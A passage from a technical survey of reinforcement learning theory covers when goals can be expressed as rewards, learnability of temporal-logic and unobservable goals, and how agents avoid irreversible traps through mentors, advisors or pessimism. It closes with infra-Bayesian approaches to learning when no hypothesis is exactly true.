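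In another of their examples, the only acceptable policy takes a particular action in a state that the agent never reaches. No reward can favour that policy over one that differs only in that state. This example is less of a problem for the reward hypothesis, because the two policies produce identical histories, and Bowling and colleagues do not count differences between such policies as part of a goal.

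Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists, in time polynomial in the size of the environment. A policy's value is a sum of rewards, each weighted by how often the policy is expected to collect it, so the requirement that one policy beat another is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. The algorithm compares the acceptable policies with those that differ from one of them in a single state, and solves the resulting inequalities by linear programming. In experiments on small environments, nearly every setting included some randomly chosen tasks with no suitable reward, and the share of such tasks grew as the acceptable policies became less alike.

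They also show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments even though no single reward works in both. A designer who starts from a list of acceptable policies therefore has to know the environment to choose a reward. Bowling and colleagues avoid this requirement by starting from a ranking of histories that holds in every environment.

### Risk and conflicting objectives

Aversion to risk can also require memory. Suppose an agent first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses whether to add 0 or 1. Always adding 1 gives a mean total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. Adding whichever number it did not receive always gives a total of 1. An agent that judges plans by their mean total, minus more than 2 for each unit of variance, prefers the second plan but cannot follow it without remembering the first number.

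Bowling and colleagues attribute this to the fifth axiom and suggest adding the missing information to the state. That fixes this example, but a variance penalty also violates independence. With a penalty of 4 per unit of variance, the agent prefers a certain 1 to a certain 0.9. If it wins the prize only when a coin lands heads, and otherwise gets nothing, it prefers to play for 0.9 because that toss has less variance. Adding memory to the state does not remove this reversal.

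A more common objection is that real goals conflict. *Reward is not enough* (Glukhov, 2022) argues that a kitchen robot that maximises only cleanliness might destroy the utensils, the pets and the family, and that the rewards of real agents nearly always have several dimensions. The paper disputes a stronger claim than the reward hypothesis, that reward maximisation is enough to explain intelligence. Its example shows that cleanliness is the wrong reward, but a better one may exist. For example, a single number can balance a taxi's safety against its punctuality if the designer's ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms.

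Several rewards together can express goals that a single reward cannot. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that a Markov reward with enough dimensions can characterise any set of deterministic policies. In the workshop, one reward could count the shifts of machine 1 and another those of machine 2, and the owner could accept any policy that gives each machine enough shifts. Bowling and colleagues point out that anyone who uses several rewards to express such a goal gives up at least one axiom.

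### Goals in temporal logic

A goal can also be a condition on the agent's whole future. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which computer scientists first used to check that systems behave as intended, adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The main ones are G for "always", F for "eventually", X for "at the next step" and U for "until". The formula "G up" requires a balanced pole never to fall, and "F G up" requires a swinging pendulum to reach the upright position at some point and stay there. The agent maximises the probability that its infinite history satisfies the formula.

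In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) call one of these goals learnable if an agent can, with probability at least 1 − δ, find a policy whose chance of success is within ε of the best, using a number of samples polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. They prove that a goal is learnable if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether its formula is true. "Working now and at the next step" meets this condition, but "eventually working" and "always working" do not.

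The counterexample for "eventually" needs only two environments. Suppose a repairer has two methods for a broken machine. On each attempt, one method fixes the machine with probability p, the other ruins it with probability p, and otherwise nothing changes. The repairer does not know which method is which or how large p is, but may practise on as many broken machines as time allows.

Repeating the right method eventually succeeds with probability 1, however small p is, while the wrong method never succeeds. Until one of the practice machines changes, the repairer can only guess. If p is one in a billion, a million attempts have only about a 0.1% chance of producing a change. For any number of attempts, p can be small enough that the repairer will probably see no change, so no finite number of samples guarantees a policy much better than a guess.

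A reward of 1 when the machine first works, with no discounting before then, expresses the same goal as the logical formula and is just as hard to learn to maximise, so the difficulty does not come from the logical notation. Discounting makes the problem learnable by changing the goal. With γ = 0.99 and p at one in a billion, the right method is worth only about one ten-millionth, so an agent that picks the wrong one loses almost nothing.

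Yang and colleagues list other ways to avoid the problem, including making assumptions about the environment. If the repairer knew that p was at least 0.001, about 4,600 attempts would have a 99% chance of revealing the right method. Other researchers keep the notation but change what its operators mean, for example by discounting. It was an open question which of these variants are learnable.

### Goals about things the agent does not observe

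Bowling and colleagues also allow the histories to be those of a designer, who sends the agent rewards and may see more than it does. This covers goals about things the agent cannot see, provided someone else can see them and report on them at every step, but often nobody can. Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, gives the example of a woman in Dominica who donates money to prevent malaria in Africa. She cares whether someone there survives, but may never find out.

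The obvious workaround is to reward the agent for what its observations imply about the quantity it cares about. Let U(x) be the utility of a state of the world x, and let d be everything the agent has observed. Given a joint prior over x and d, define

U′(d) = E[ U(x) | d ].

For example, if the donor believes that a charity delivers its nets with probability 0.8, and that delivering them prevents ten cases, then a receipt for her donation counts as eight cases prevented. Averaging U′ over the possible observations gives the expected value of U, so the same policies are Bayes-optimal for both.

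*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) raises three problems with replacing U, a utility function over states of the world, with U′, its expected value given the agent's observations. First, efficient learning depends on assumptions about the utility function, and an assumption that is natural for U may make no sense for U′. For example, the number of people with malaria is a simple function of the state of the world, but estimating it from a lifetime of receipts and news reports is complicated. Second, a guarantee about U′ need not imply one about U, because U′ averages over possible worlds and the agent lives in only one of them. Third, agents with different senses have different observations, with no natural joint prior over them, so we cannot use U′ to define whether two agents want the same thing.

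An example from Kosoy's earlier essay shows how serious the second problem is. At every step, a donor gives to one of two charities. One prevents a case of malaria with each donation, and the other achieves nothing. Her reward is 1/2 at the start, and after that it is 1 if her last donation went to the charity that works and 0 if it did not. She can switch charities at any time, so she cannot fall into a trap, and she considers only two hypotheses, one of which is true. But she gets the same observation whatever she does, so she can never learn which charity works.

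At even odds, her expected reward is 1/2 at every step, whatever she does. With γ = 0.9, her discounted rewards add up to 5 in expectation, while a donor who knew the right charity would collect 9.5, so her Bayesian regret is 4.5. Her regret measured by U′ is zero, because U′ is always 1/2 and no policy could do better, so she would count as a perfect learner under a theorem about U′.

### Rewards that an experiment can reveal

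Kosoy attributes the problem in the example to giving different rewards to states that are indistinguishable by any observation. Whether people have malaria is different, because someone could test them. She therefore defines an instrumental state by the probabilities of future observations under every possible course of action, so two states that would look the same under every possible experiment are the same instrumental state.

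An instrumental reward function assigns a number to each instrumental state. It must be continuous, and the reward of a mixture of states must be the weighted average of their rewards, since no observation can distinguish the mixture from a lottery over those states. Kosoy proves that for every such function there is an experiment that is certain to end and whose results the agent can score so that the average score equals the reward of the starting state.

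An experiment that would reveal the reward may also interfere with the goal. In one of Kosoy's examples, an agent uses levers to shape metal inside a closed box. It can open a shutter to look at the result, but opening the shutter makes the machinery move chaotically and ruins the metal. To keep the metal in the shape it wants, the agent has to leave the shutter closed most of the time. Rewards can also be unknown when the agent sees everything. A robot that sorts gold and silver balls by weight can see every ball, but has to weigh some to find out which metal is heavier.

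Kosoy proves a regret bound for problems like the robot's, where the agent observes the state but does not know how the environment works and so cannot tell what each state is worth. Total regret grows no faster than T^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor, where T is the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ). The bound also grows with the expected length of the experiments and the complexity of the class of possible rewards, and it requires an environment without traps. When the agent observes its rewards, regret of order √T is possible.

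A rough calculation explains the difference. If the agent spends m steps of a T-step horizon on experiments, it loses about m in reward. Its estimates are then off by about 1/√m, which reduces its total reward by up to T/√m. The two losses balance when m is about T^(2/3), or about 10,000 steps of experiments for a horizon of a million steps.

The theory of partial monitoring studies this trade-off in problems without states, where a learner repeatedly chooses an action and sees a signal that may not reveal the reward. In finite problems, the best achievable worst-case regret over T rounds is zero or grows as √T, T^(2/3) or T, up to logarithmic factors. Choosing between two repairers whose scores are visible belongs to the √T class. If only costly inspections reveal the scores, regret grows as T^(2/3). The donor who never gets any news is in the T class, where learning is hopeless. Kosoy proposes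 extending this classification to environments with states, where ruling out traps is not enough to make a goal learnable.

Instrumental rewards exclude some reasonable goals. Suppose a bodyguard robot can save its client only by stopping a bullet that will destroy the robot. If the robot receives the same blank observation forever after its destruction, then every future in which it is destroyed is the same instrumental state and has the same reward, so the robot's goals cannot depend on whether the client survives in those futures.

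Instrumental rewards are also awkward to write down, since most people think about malaria in terms of patients, not experiments. Kosoy later proposed hidden reward functions, which start from an ontology. This is a set of states described in the terms of the goal, with rules that leave many details of the world open. The reward depends on these states, and each hypothesis about the environment has to include a translation from its own detailed states into them. The agent can then learn about mosquitoes and supply chains without changing what counts as a case of malaria. However, this definition does not guarantee that the agent can discover the reward, and the donor's problem fits it. One of the open problems in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* was to characterise the hidden rewards that an experiment can reveal.

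### The case for expected utility

Hidden and instrumental rewards change what the utility function measures, but the agent still maximises expected utility. Critics of expected utility maximisation as an ideal usually dispute one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms or cite experiments in which people violate them.

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy replies that the axioms were never meant as a conclusive proof. In her view, a few plausible assumptions lead to a narrow mathematical object, which is some evidence that the object is useful. She gives more weight to the theories others have built with it, including control theory, game theory and reinforcement learning theory. She challenges critics to produce a better alternative, or a concrete problem that expected utility cannot solve.

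She is also unconvinced by the experiments. She suspects that many would not replicate, and observes that people often change their behaviour when they learn that it was irrational. This suggests that the irrationality comes from limited information, limited computation or noise, rather than from what they want. Bowling and colleagues similarly separate a person's goals from the behaviour that results.

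This answer works well against evidence that people make mistakes, but less well against people who would still reject an axiom after thinking it over. The owner with the waste permit, for example, has made no mistake. The success of existing theories is also limited evidence, because researchers have put far less work into the alternatives.

Kosoy accepts that some departures from expected utility are useful. An agent can maximise its worst-case expected utility over a set of beliefs, choose at random from the best few per cent of its options, or maximise the product of several parties' expected utilities, as in Nash bargaining. She argues that all three can be rewritten in terms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theory, for instance by treating the worst case as an opponent's choice in a zero-sum game.

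The permit can be rewritten in a similar way. The owner's best plan is to run the machine fast half the time and slowly the other half, which earns 7 on average and uses up the whole permit. A fixed charge for waste can't make this plan the only optimal one. If each unit costs less than 6, the owner should always run the machine fast, and if it costs more than 6, always slowly. At exactly 6, every mixture is equally good. But if an opponent sets the charge after seeing the owner's plan, and the owner pays it on any expected waste above 0.5 units and earns it on any shortfall, then the half-and-half plan is the only one that guarantees 7. Expected utility can therefore handle the permit, but only in a game against an opponent, which requires more than the single reward signal of the original hypothesis.

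## Environments in which mistakes cannot be undone

Even an agent with a clear goal can lose all chance of achieving it through one bad action. The regret bounds described so far assume that this cannot happen, but in many real environments it can. An attempted repair can permanently break a machine, and an opponent may never forgive one insult.

### Traps

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines traps for a very patient agent, one whose discount factor γ approaches 1. It multiplies each value by 1 − γ, which turns the value into a weighted average of future rewards. An action is safe if, in the limit, it keeps this average as high as any other action would. Otherwise it leads into a trap. Running a broken machine for one more step loses a little reward but is not a trap, because the long-run average stays at 10/11. Scrapping the machine is a trap because it lowers the average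 to zero.

Oddly, this definition implies that no action is a trap if everything ends in the same state whatever the agent does, as it may with the heat death of the universe. With a fixed discount, traps become a matter of degree, and any action that loses a substantial fraction of the value counts as one.

Suppose an agent has two buttons. In environment 1, pressing A leads to a reward of −1 at every step forever, and pressing B leads to +1 forever. In environment 2, the buttons are swapped. Let p be the probability that the agent presses A. Before it presses a button, the agent has seen nothing that differs between the environments, so p is the same in both. Over T steps, its expected regret is 2pT in environment 1 and 2(1 − p)T in environment 2. These add up to 2T, so at least one is T or more. Choosing by a fair coin toss gives exactly T in both.

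Letting the agent wait, with a reward of 0, does not help. Each step of waiting adds 1 to the regret in either environment. Once the agent presses a button, each remaining step adds 2 in one environment and nothing in the other, so the two regrets still average T. Therefore no learner can have sublinear regret on a hypothesis class that contains both environments, such as the class of all computable environments. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

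### Agents that try everything

The impossibility proof does not apply to asymptotic optimality, because this standard ignores what an agent loses by falling into a trap. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that agents that meet the standard are in danger for that reason.

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem is about an agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. They call an event, such as the agent's destruction, accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan of k steps would cause the event with probability at least ε. They prove that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or stops being accessible. In the second case they call the agent incapacitated, because an agent that can no longer find any way to destroy itself has usually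 lost many other abilities too.

The theorem's one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven, is that the agent's value does not approach the highest value possible. Suppose the agent carries out some dangerous plan 99 times and never again. There is a computable environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the plan's hundredth execution and then gives maximal rewards forever. Nothing the agent has seen rules this environment out, and in it the agent's value does not converge to the optimum, because the agent never carries out the plan a hundredth time. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore repeat the plan infinitely often. If each attempt destroys the agent with probability 0.001, it survives 1,000 attempts with probability 0.37 and 10,000 with probability 0.00005.

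The same happens to a weakly asymptotically optimal agent, which has to be optimal only on average over time, if the dangerous situation makes up a positive fraction of its life. Thompson sampling and Inq try everything even where the No Heaven assumption fails.

The theorem does not establish when the disaster will happen, and it assumes that the agent must be optimal in every computable environment, including those where the hundredth jump off a cliff leads to paradise. An agent that excludes such environments from the start can stop jumping. One of the three wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and although he never tried, it bothered him that he might be missing out.

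AIXI can also stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a safe action gives a reward of 1/2 per step, and a second action gives 1 from some unknown date onwards and 0 before then. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the date never coming and 1/4 to its having already come. With γ = 0.9, trying the second action once at the start is worth at least 0.5875 on average, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the date will never come rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so a Bayes-optimal agent gives up. It may be wrong to give up, but the same caution can also keep it alive.

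### Why Bayes-optimal planning becomes hard

Traps do not affect the definition of a Bayes-optimal policy. If the agent with two buttons gives environment 1 a probability of 0.7, the Bayes-optimal policy is to press B, which earns 0.4 per step on average. But this policy is not guaranteed to do well in environment 2, where it earns −1 forever.

Such a policy is hard to compute. Suppose an agent walks through 100 rooms in order, each with a left and a right door. Under each of its hypotheses, one door in each of three rooms leads to a garden with a reward of 1 per step forever. Every other door leads to the next room or, in the last room, to an inescapable cellar with no reward. Each hypothesis on its own is a small deterministic MDP with an obvious solution.

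Now suppose the agent considers 500 such hypotheses equally likely. Until it finds the garden, it learns only that the doors it has already taken were wrong, so its plan is a list of 100 doors, one for each room. A patient Bayes-optimal agent picks the list that leads to the garden under as many hypotheses as possible. This is the maximum satisfiability problem, which is NP-hard, and no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. If the last room led back to the first, the agent could go left everywhere and then right everywhere, and it would be sure to find the garden within 200 steps.

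When mistakes are recoverable, a method that takes little compute, such as Thompson sampling, can generally come close to Bayes-optimal over a long life, because its errors lose little reward in comparison. With traps, the agent has to get the order of its experiments right the first time. Approximation is still possible. For example, choosing doors at random finds the garden with probability 7/8. Kosoy lists approximation algorithms for this kind of planning as an open direction.

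### Assuming that traps do not exist

The usual remedy is to assume a communicating environment or regular resets, so that all the earlier regret bounds apply. An algorithm that relies on this assumption behaves very badly when it is false. UCB-VI, for example, would press the fatal button because it had never pressed it before. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for sublinear regret in sufficiently general classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

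### Asking an advisor

In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can hand any decision to an advisor. The advisor acts, and the agent sees both the action and its result. The advisor must be "sane", meaning that it never takes an action that leads into a trap, and that in every state it takes the best long-term action with probability above some ε. A sane advisor may still perform quite poorly. If every action is safe, an advisor that chooses at random is sane, so an agent that always delegated could have linear regret.

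The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the advisor's policy. It uses Thompson sampling with two additions:

1. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action is safe, because a sane advisor never enters traps, and the agent takes it. If not, it delegates.
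2. It strikes off any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

In the two-button example, the agent delegates to the advisor once. The advisor presses B, which it would never do in environment 2, so the agent can rule out environment 2.

Kosoy proves that total regret grows at most as h^(3/4), where h = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, and that the number of delegations grows at most as h^(1/4). If we ignore the other factors, these bounds are about 32,000 units of reward and 32 delegations for a horizon of a million steps. Those factors are large, however, and the regret bound grows with the number of hypotheses to the power 3/2. With ten hypotheses, five actions, ε = 0.1, and recoverable errors that each lose about 1 unit of reward, the bound is informative only for horizons above about 70 million steps, even if the theorem's unspecified constant is 1. The agent must also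 know its discount factor in advance, and the theorem covers only MDPs with finitely many states.

The assumption of a sane advisor is also strong. When Kosoy set out her research agenda in 2018, Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, objected in the discussion that an advisor who acts sensibly alone may not do so halfway through someone else's plan. If the agent has begun to build a nuclear reactor, an advisor who doesn't understand reactors cannot safely take over. Kosoy agreed that this was a real problem. She suggested, though she had not analysed the idea formally, that the advisor keep a diary of its reasoning, which the agent would also have to keep up. Such an advisor would not build a reactor without a written explanation of reactors, so the agent would not either.

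Cohen and colleagues drop the restriction to finitely many states. Their agent, Mentee, is Bayesian and considers all computable environments. It hands control to a mentor with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn from the mentor's actions and their results. They prove that this probability goes to zero and that Mentee's value eventually at least matches the mentor's. They give no convergence rate. Only Mentee's exploration is safe, and Mentee can still destroy itself by generalising badly when it acts on its own judgement.

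Mentee was tested on a 10 × 10 grid where each cell held a trap with probability 0.2. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps and earned more on average than Thompson sampling, Inq and the mentor.

### How much help is enough

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) ask how often an agent has to consult its mentor if it never sees exactly the same situation twice. In their model, the payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of surviving to the end. The agent never sees these probabilities, but it can apply advice to similar situations. If the mentor recommends an action in situation x′, then taking it in situation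 x adds a risk of at most L times the distance between x and x′. They call this local generalization.

Their first result is that if the number of queries grows more slowly than T, then in the worst case the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would. Suppose that situations are points between 0 and 1, with L = 1, and that the agent queries the mentor 1,000 times in a million steps. Suppose also that the line is divided into 10,000 sections, and a separate coin toss decides which of two actions is right in each. The agent never queries in at least 9,000 of the sections, and there it chooses the wrong action about half the time. Each wrong action adds an average risk of 0.000025, so 450,000 of them leave about a one in 80,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

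The coin tosses make the mentor's policy impossible to learn. The agent can do much better if the policy belongs to a class that an ordinary online learner could learn and the situations are not too concentrated in small regions. It runs a standard algorithm that predicts the mentor's choice, and asks for help whenever the situation is too far from every earlier query in which the mentor chose the predicted action. The algorithm keeps mistakes rare, and the distance check limits the harm from each one. With one-dimensional situations and a million steps, the extra risk of catastrophe over the whole run is about 1%, and the agent makes about 100,000 queries, again ignoring constants.

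The 2025 paper extends this to MDPs with traps and infinitely many states, where the agent must also earn reward. Regret is now the difference between the mentor's total reward and the agent's, when each starts from the same state. If the agent's mistakes have a total probability δ of diverting it from the course the mentor would have taken, they cost at most about δT in reward. A total risk that goes to zero therefore gives sublinear regret. Plaut and colleagues prove that regret and queries both grow roughly as

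T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. For a million steps, this is about 32,000 when n = 1, but about 530,000 when n = 10, so the agent may ask for help on more than half of its steps. It also has to know the class of policies the mentor might follow, and needs an exact measure of the distance between states. Unlike Kosoy's theorem, this one does not promise that the agent will ever outperform its mentor.

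### Pessimism and safe sets

An agent without an advisor can be pessimistic. It keeps a set of models that are plausible given its data and chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward across the set. If an agent with two buttons can also wait, its worst case is −1 per step for each button and 0 for waiting, so it waits forever. It avoids the trap, but it earns T less reward than an agent that knows which button is good.

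The more models a pessimistic agent considers, the more cautious it is. Suppose a machine's owner thinks a new lubricant will raise earnings by 10% with probability 0.97 and ruin the machine with probability 0.03. A Bayes-optimal owner uses the lubricant, because average earnings rise by about 7%. A pessimist who considers only the likeliest models, up to a total probability of 0.95, also uses it. A pessimist who goes up to 0.99 must also consider the model in which the machine is ruined, and so refuses. Michael Cohen and Hutter studied an agent of this kind in 2020, and gave it a mentor to explore on its behalf because pessimism discourages exploration.

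Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study what an agent can achieve by being cautious when it has no mentor. At each step, the agent sees a situation x and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or follows an existing policy. The policy's reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. It is positive at the origin, which represents a familiar situation, and changes by at most L per unit of distance.

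An agent that tries the policy in the first situation it meets, however strange, can have infinite expected regret. Caution does not help, however, if every situation is strange. Suppose L = 1 and all situations in a run of 1,000 steps lie 1,000 units from the origin. The policy might earn 1 in every situation or −999 in every situation. Trying it once adds 999 to regret if it is bad, and never trying it leads to a regret of 1,000 if it is good, so no agent can guarantee sublinear regret. The two-button argument therefore still applies when the agent can abstain.

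The algorithm acts only within a trusted region around the origin, where no single mistake can cause more than a fixed loss, and stops acting wherever the evidence shows that acting is harmful. The region is larger for longer runs. If situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, regret is sublinear, but the bound grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

A stricter agent would act only where it could prove it was safe to do so, and would expand this region as it learned. If the policy's reward is 0.4 at the origin and L = 1, it cannot do harm within a distance of 0.4. If its reward is 0.3 at that edge, it is safe out to 0.7 in the same direction, and so on. The agent stops where the reward falls to zero, so it never discovers a region of high reward on the far side of a dangerous one. Another agent might take only actions that it can probably reverse. This rule excludes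 permanent improvements as well as disasters, because pressing the good button is as irreversible as pressing the bad one.

Kosoy has proposed a general version of this approach, the "expanding safety envelope", for agents with a prior over environments. She expects that an agent with a rich prior can identify new safe actions only approximately. She hopes for a different guarantee in place of a regret bound. It would apply whenever the agent's beliefs come close to a prior under which it can discover safe actions one after another.

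### How people avoid traps

Relying on an advisor leaves open how the advisor learned which mistakes to avoid. Children can explore because their parents keep them away from fatal mistakes, but no one did this for humanity as a whole. Evolution supplied some knowledge, but that raises the question of how evolution avoided destroying all life. In 2018 Kosoy suggested that people avoid traps mainly because they live in a fairly forgiving world and, on some level, know it. A single person or small group can rarely ruin things for everyone, so human history is a little like learning in episodes, with each life as one episode.

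Taylor replied that people avoid traps by thinking. They did not need trial and error to learn that nuclear war was a bad idea, and governments restricted CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, on the basis of scientific understanding. Kosoy answered that by "learning" she meant only that the agent does not know its environment at the start, which does not limit how much it can think. However well an agent reasons, it cannot tell which of the two buttons is good, so a theory still needs an assumption that excludes such cases. She also considered CFCs a weak counterexample because, as far as she knew, governments acted only after some damage was apparent.

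Kosoy's more refined hypothesis was that the world has layers, and that an agent can safely explore one layer and learn enough from it to explore the next. For example, people knew enough to reject nuclear war before they had the means to fight one on a large scale. Taylor doubted this, pointing out that most species have gone extinct and that avoiding nuclear war takes continual effort. Taylor would rely on a good prior, as AIXI does, and give up guarantees that hold in every environment in a broad class. An agent that used Thompson sampling and gave a 5% probability to nuclear war being beneficial would start one in 5% of its intervals. Kosoy thought that a suitable learner would discard that hypothesis before acting on it, but she had not formalized this.

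She objected to relying on the prior, arguing that Bayesian agents with simple priors are often paranoid. An agent that finds it plausible that raising its left arm leads to hell will never raise it, and so will never learn whether it does. The scientists who first experimented with electricity did not know enough physics to rule out destroying the world, but their optimism served them well. Taylor answered that evolution had tried many priors and kept one that worked, but agreed that the existence of a simple prior that works in this universe needs an explanation.

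Neither Kosoy nor Taylor had a precise statement of what makes a world forgiving. Kosoy pointed out that such a statement can easily be empty. One could call a class of environments forgiving if some basic policy avoids traps in all of them, but every learnable class meets this definition, because its own learning algorithm can serve as the basic policy. The condition is informative only if the basic policy has to be simple in some way, such as requiring little computation. Taylor did not object to looking for such a condition, but did not expect the real world to satisfy it, and would not consider an algorithm that depended on it safe to run.

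## Learning when no hypothesis is true

Even in a world without traps, an agent can do badly forever if all its hypotheses are false. Most of the guarantees so far assume realizability, which a limited agent can rarely count on. To plan with a hypothesis, the agent has to compute what it predicts, so it can only use hypotheses it can simulate, and it cannot simulate the real world exactly. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that an exact Markov description of the world would have an astronomically large state space, and that simulating physical law takes far more computation than the agent has. Knowing the laws of physics exactly would not help, because the agent could not work out what they imply for its next action. Other agents of similar power make the environment even harder to simulate.

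A larger hypothesis class helps only up to a point. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* cites the no-free-lunch theorems of learning theory, which imply that an agent cannot treat every environment as possible.

### Confidently wrong

Suppose a firm chooses each day between two repairers. Repairer B always earns it 0.5. Repairer A earns it 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing, so A is better by 0.1 a day on average. The firm also records whether it rains, which has no effect on repairs. It starts with even odds on two hypotheses:

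| | Chance of rain | Chance that A succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.7 | 0.45 |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Both hypotheses are false, but hypothesis 2 would lead the firm to the better repairer. But Bayes' rule weighs a hypothesis by everything it predicts, and the error about rain lowers a hypothesis's probability more than the error about repairs does. Each day with A therefore typically multiplies the odds in favour of hypothesis 1 by about 1.04. Once the odds pass 2 to 1, A's expected earnings fall below 0.5 and the firm switches to B. Rain is then the only evidence it collects, and every 100 days multiply the odds by about 3,700. The firm ends up almost certain of hypothesis 1 and loses 0.1 a day from then on.

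A third hypothesis with both numbers right would fix this, but a true hypothesis about a real firm would have to match every one of the thousands of details in its records.

### Comparison with the nearest hypothesis

Learning theorists usually respond with agnostic guarantees, which assume nothing about the environment and only ask the learner to do nearly as well as some class allows. For a class of environments, such a guarantee has the form

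Regret(T) ≤ o(T) + T · min over μ of d(μ, μ∗)

where μ∗ is the true environment, μ ranges over the hypothesis class, d is a distance between environments, and o(T) stands for a term that grows more slowly than T. In a realizable problem the minimum is zero and this is an ordinary regret bound. Otherwise the learner may go on losing some reward at every step, in proportion to the error of the nearest hypothesis.

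That can be a large loss. Let the distance d between two environments be the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event on a single day. Hypothesis 1 is the nearest to the truth, at a distance of 0.15, so the guarantee permits a loss of 0.15 a day, and the misled firm already loses no more than that.

Appel and Kosoy add that results of this kind typically need a model that is accurate in every state, whereas realistic approximations are accurate only in particular regions. A model of a machine that is accurate in normal use but wrong about fires counts as very inaccurate by this standard, even if there is never a fire. Most of the results also concern value functions rather than models of the environment.

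Another kind of agnostic guarantee compares the learner with the best policy in a class, judged in hindsight. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) reviews what is known about this kind of guarantee. In supervised learning, where a learner predicts labels from examples, some natural problems are easy in the realizable case but computationally intractable in the agnostic one. In reinforcement learning, the agnostic case is usually intractable even with unlimited computation, because the learner would need too much data. In the password game, for example, the best policy in hindsight types the right password every time, but a learner can only try the passwords in turn.

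### Sets of probabilities

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed, offers a different remedy. *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* (adamShimi, 2021) describes it as the groundwork for a theory of reinforcement learning in the nonrealizable case. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can leave part of the environment undescribed. The firm could adopt the true hypothesis that A succeeds with probability 0.6 without assigning any probability to rain.

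Formally, such a belief is a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions. The firm's set contains every joint distribution of rain and repairs in which A succeeds with probability 0.6. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) introduces the idea with an experiment that goes back to Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. For each urn, people usually value a $100 bet on red the same as a $100 bet on black, but they value both bets less for the second urn. No prior explains this, because under any single probability of red, the two bets on an urn must together be worth $100.

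A credal set does explain it. Suppose the probability of drawing red from the second urn may be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and the value of a bet is its lowest expected payoff over the set. Each bet on the second urn is then worth $40, and each bet on the first $50. Economists use the term "Knightian uncertainty", after Frank Knight, for uncertainty to which a person attaches no probabilities.

Requiring the set to be convex does not change the worst-case expected payoff, since a mixture of two distributions never gives a lower expected payoff than both of them. Randomising can now help, although it never helps a Bayesian. Someone who tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on has an expected payoff of $50 whatever the second urn contains.

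We can again treat the worst case as an opponent's choice in a game, but Kosoy stresses that the opponent need not exist. It represents caution about uncertainty that the agent cannot quantify.

### Regret against a guaranteed value

Most of the theorems concern bandits, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and no state carries over between rounds. In a robust bandit, a hypothesis h assigns a credal set h(x) to every arm x. The learner knows the class of hypotheses but not which one, h∗, is true. In each round the learner picks an arm x, and an opponent picks any distribution in h∗(x). The learner then sees an outcome y drawn from that distribution and receives the reward r(x, y). The opponent's choice may change from round to round and may depend on the whole history.

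The worst-case value of an arm, and the best value that the learner could guarantee if it knew h, are

v(x) = min over P in h(x) of E{ r(x, y) }

V = max over x of v(x)

where y follows the distribution P. Regret over T rounds is T times the V of the true hypothesis, minus the learner's expected total reward.

Suppose the true hypothesis gives arm A a mean reward between 0.4 and 0.9, and arm B a mean reward of 0.5. The worst-case values are 0.4 and 0.5, so the benchmark is 0.5. A learner that always plays B has zero regret, even if A would have yielded 0.9 every time. In that case, its ordinary regret would be 0.4 per round. A learner that always plays A has a regret of 0.1 per round if A yields 0.4, and −0.4 if A yields 0.9.

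In the password game, if the hypothesis leaves open whether any password works, the guaranteed value is zero. A learner that never finds the right password therefore has no regret against the same benchmark. Appel and Kosoy chose this benchmark because regret against the best action in hindsight can grow exponentially with episode length.

Adding hypotheses can raise the reward a learner must achieve. Suppose the class also contains the hypothesis that A gives a reward of at least 0.8, and A actually gives 0.9 every time. Both hypotheses are true, so a learner with low regret on both must average close to 0.8 or more per round. Appel and Kosoy note that such a learner's average reward approaches or exceeds the highest value that any true hypothesis guarantees.

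### Updating without changing plans

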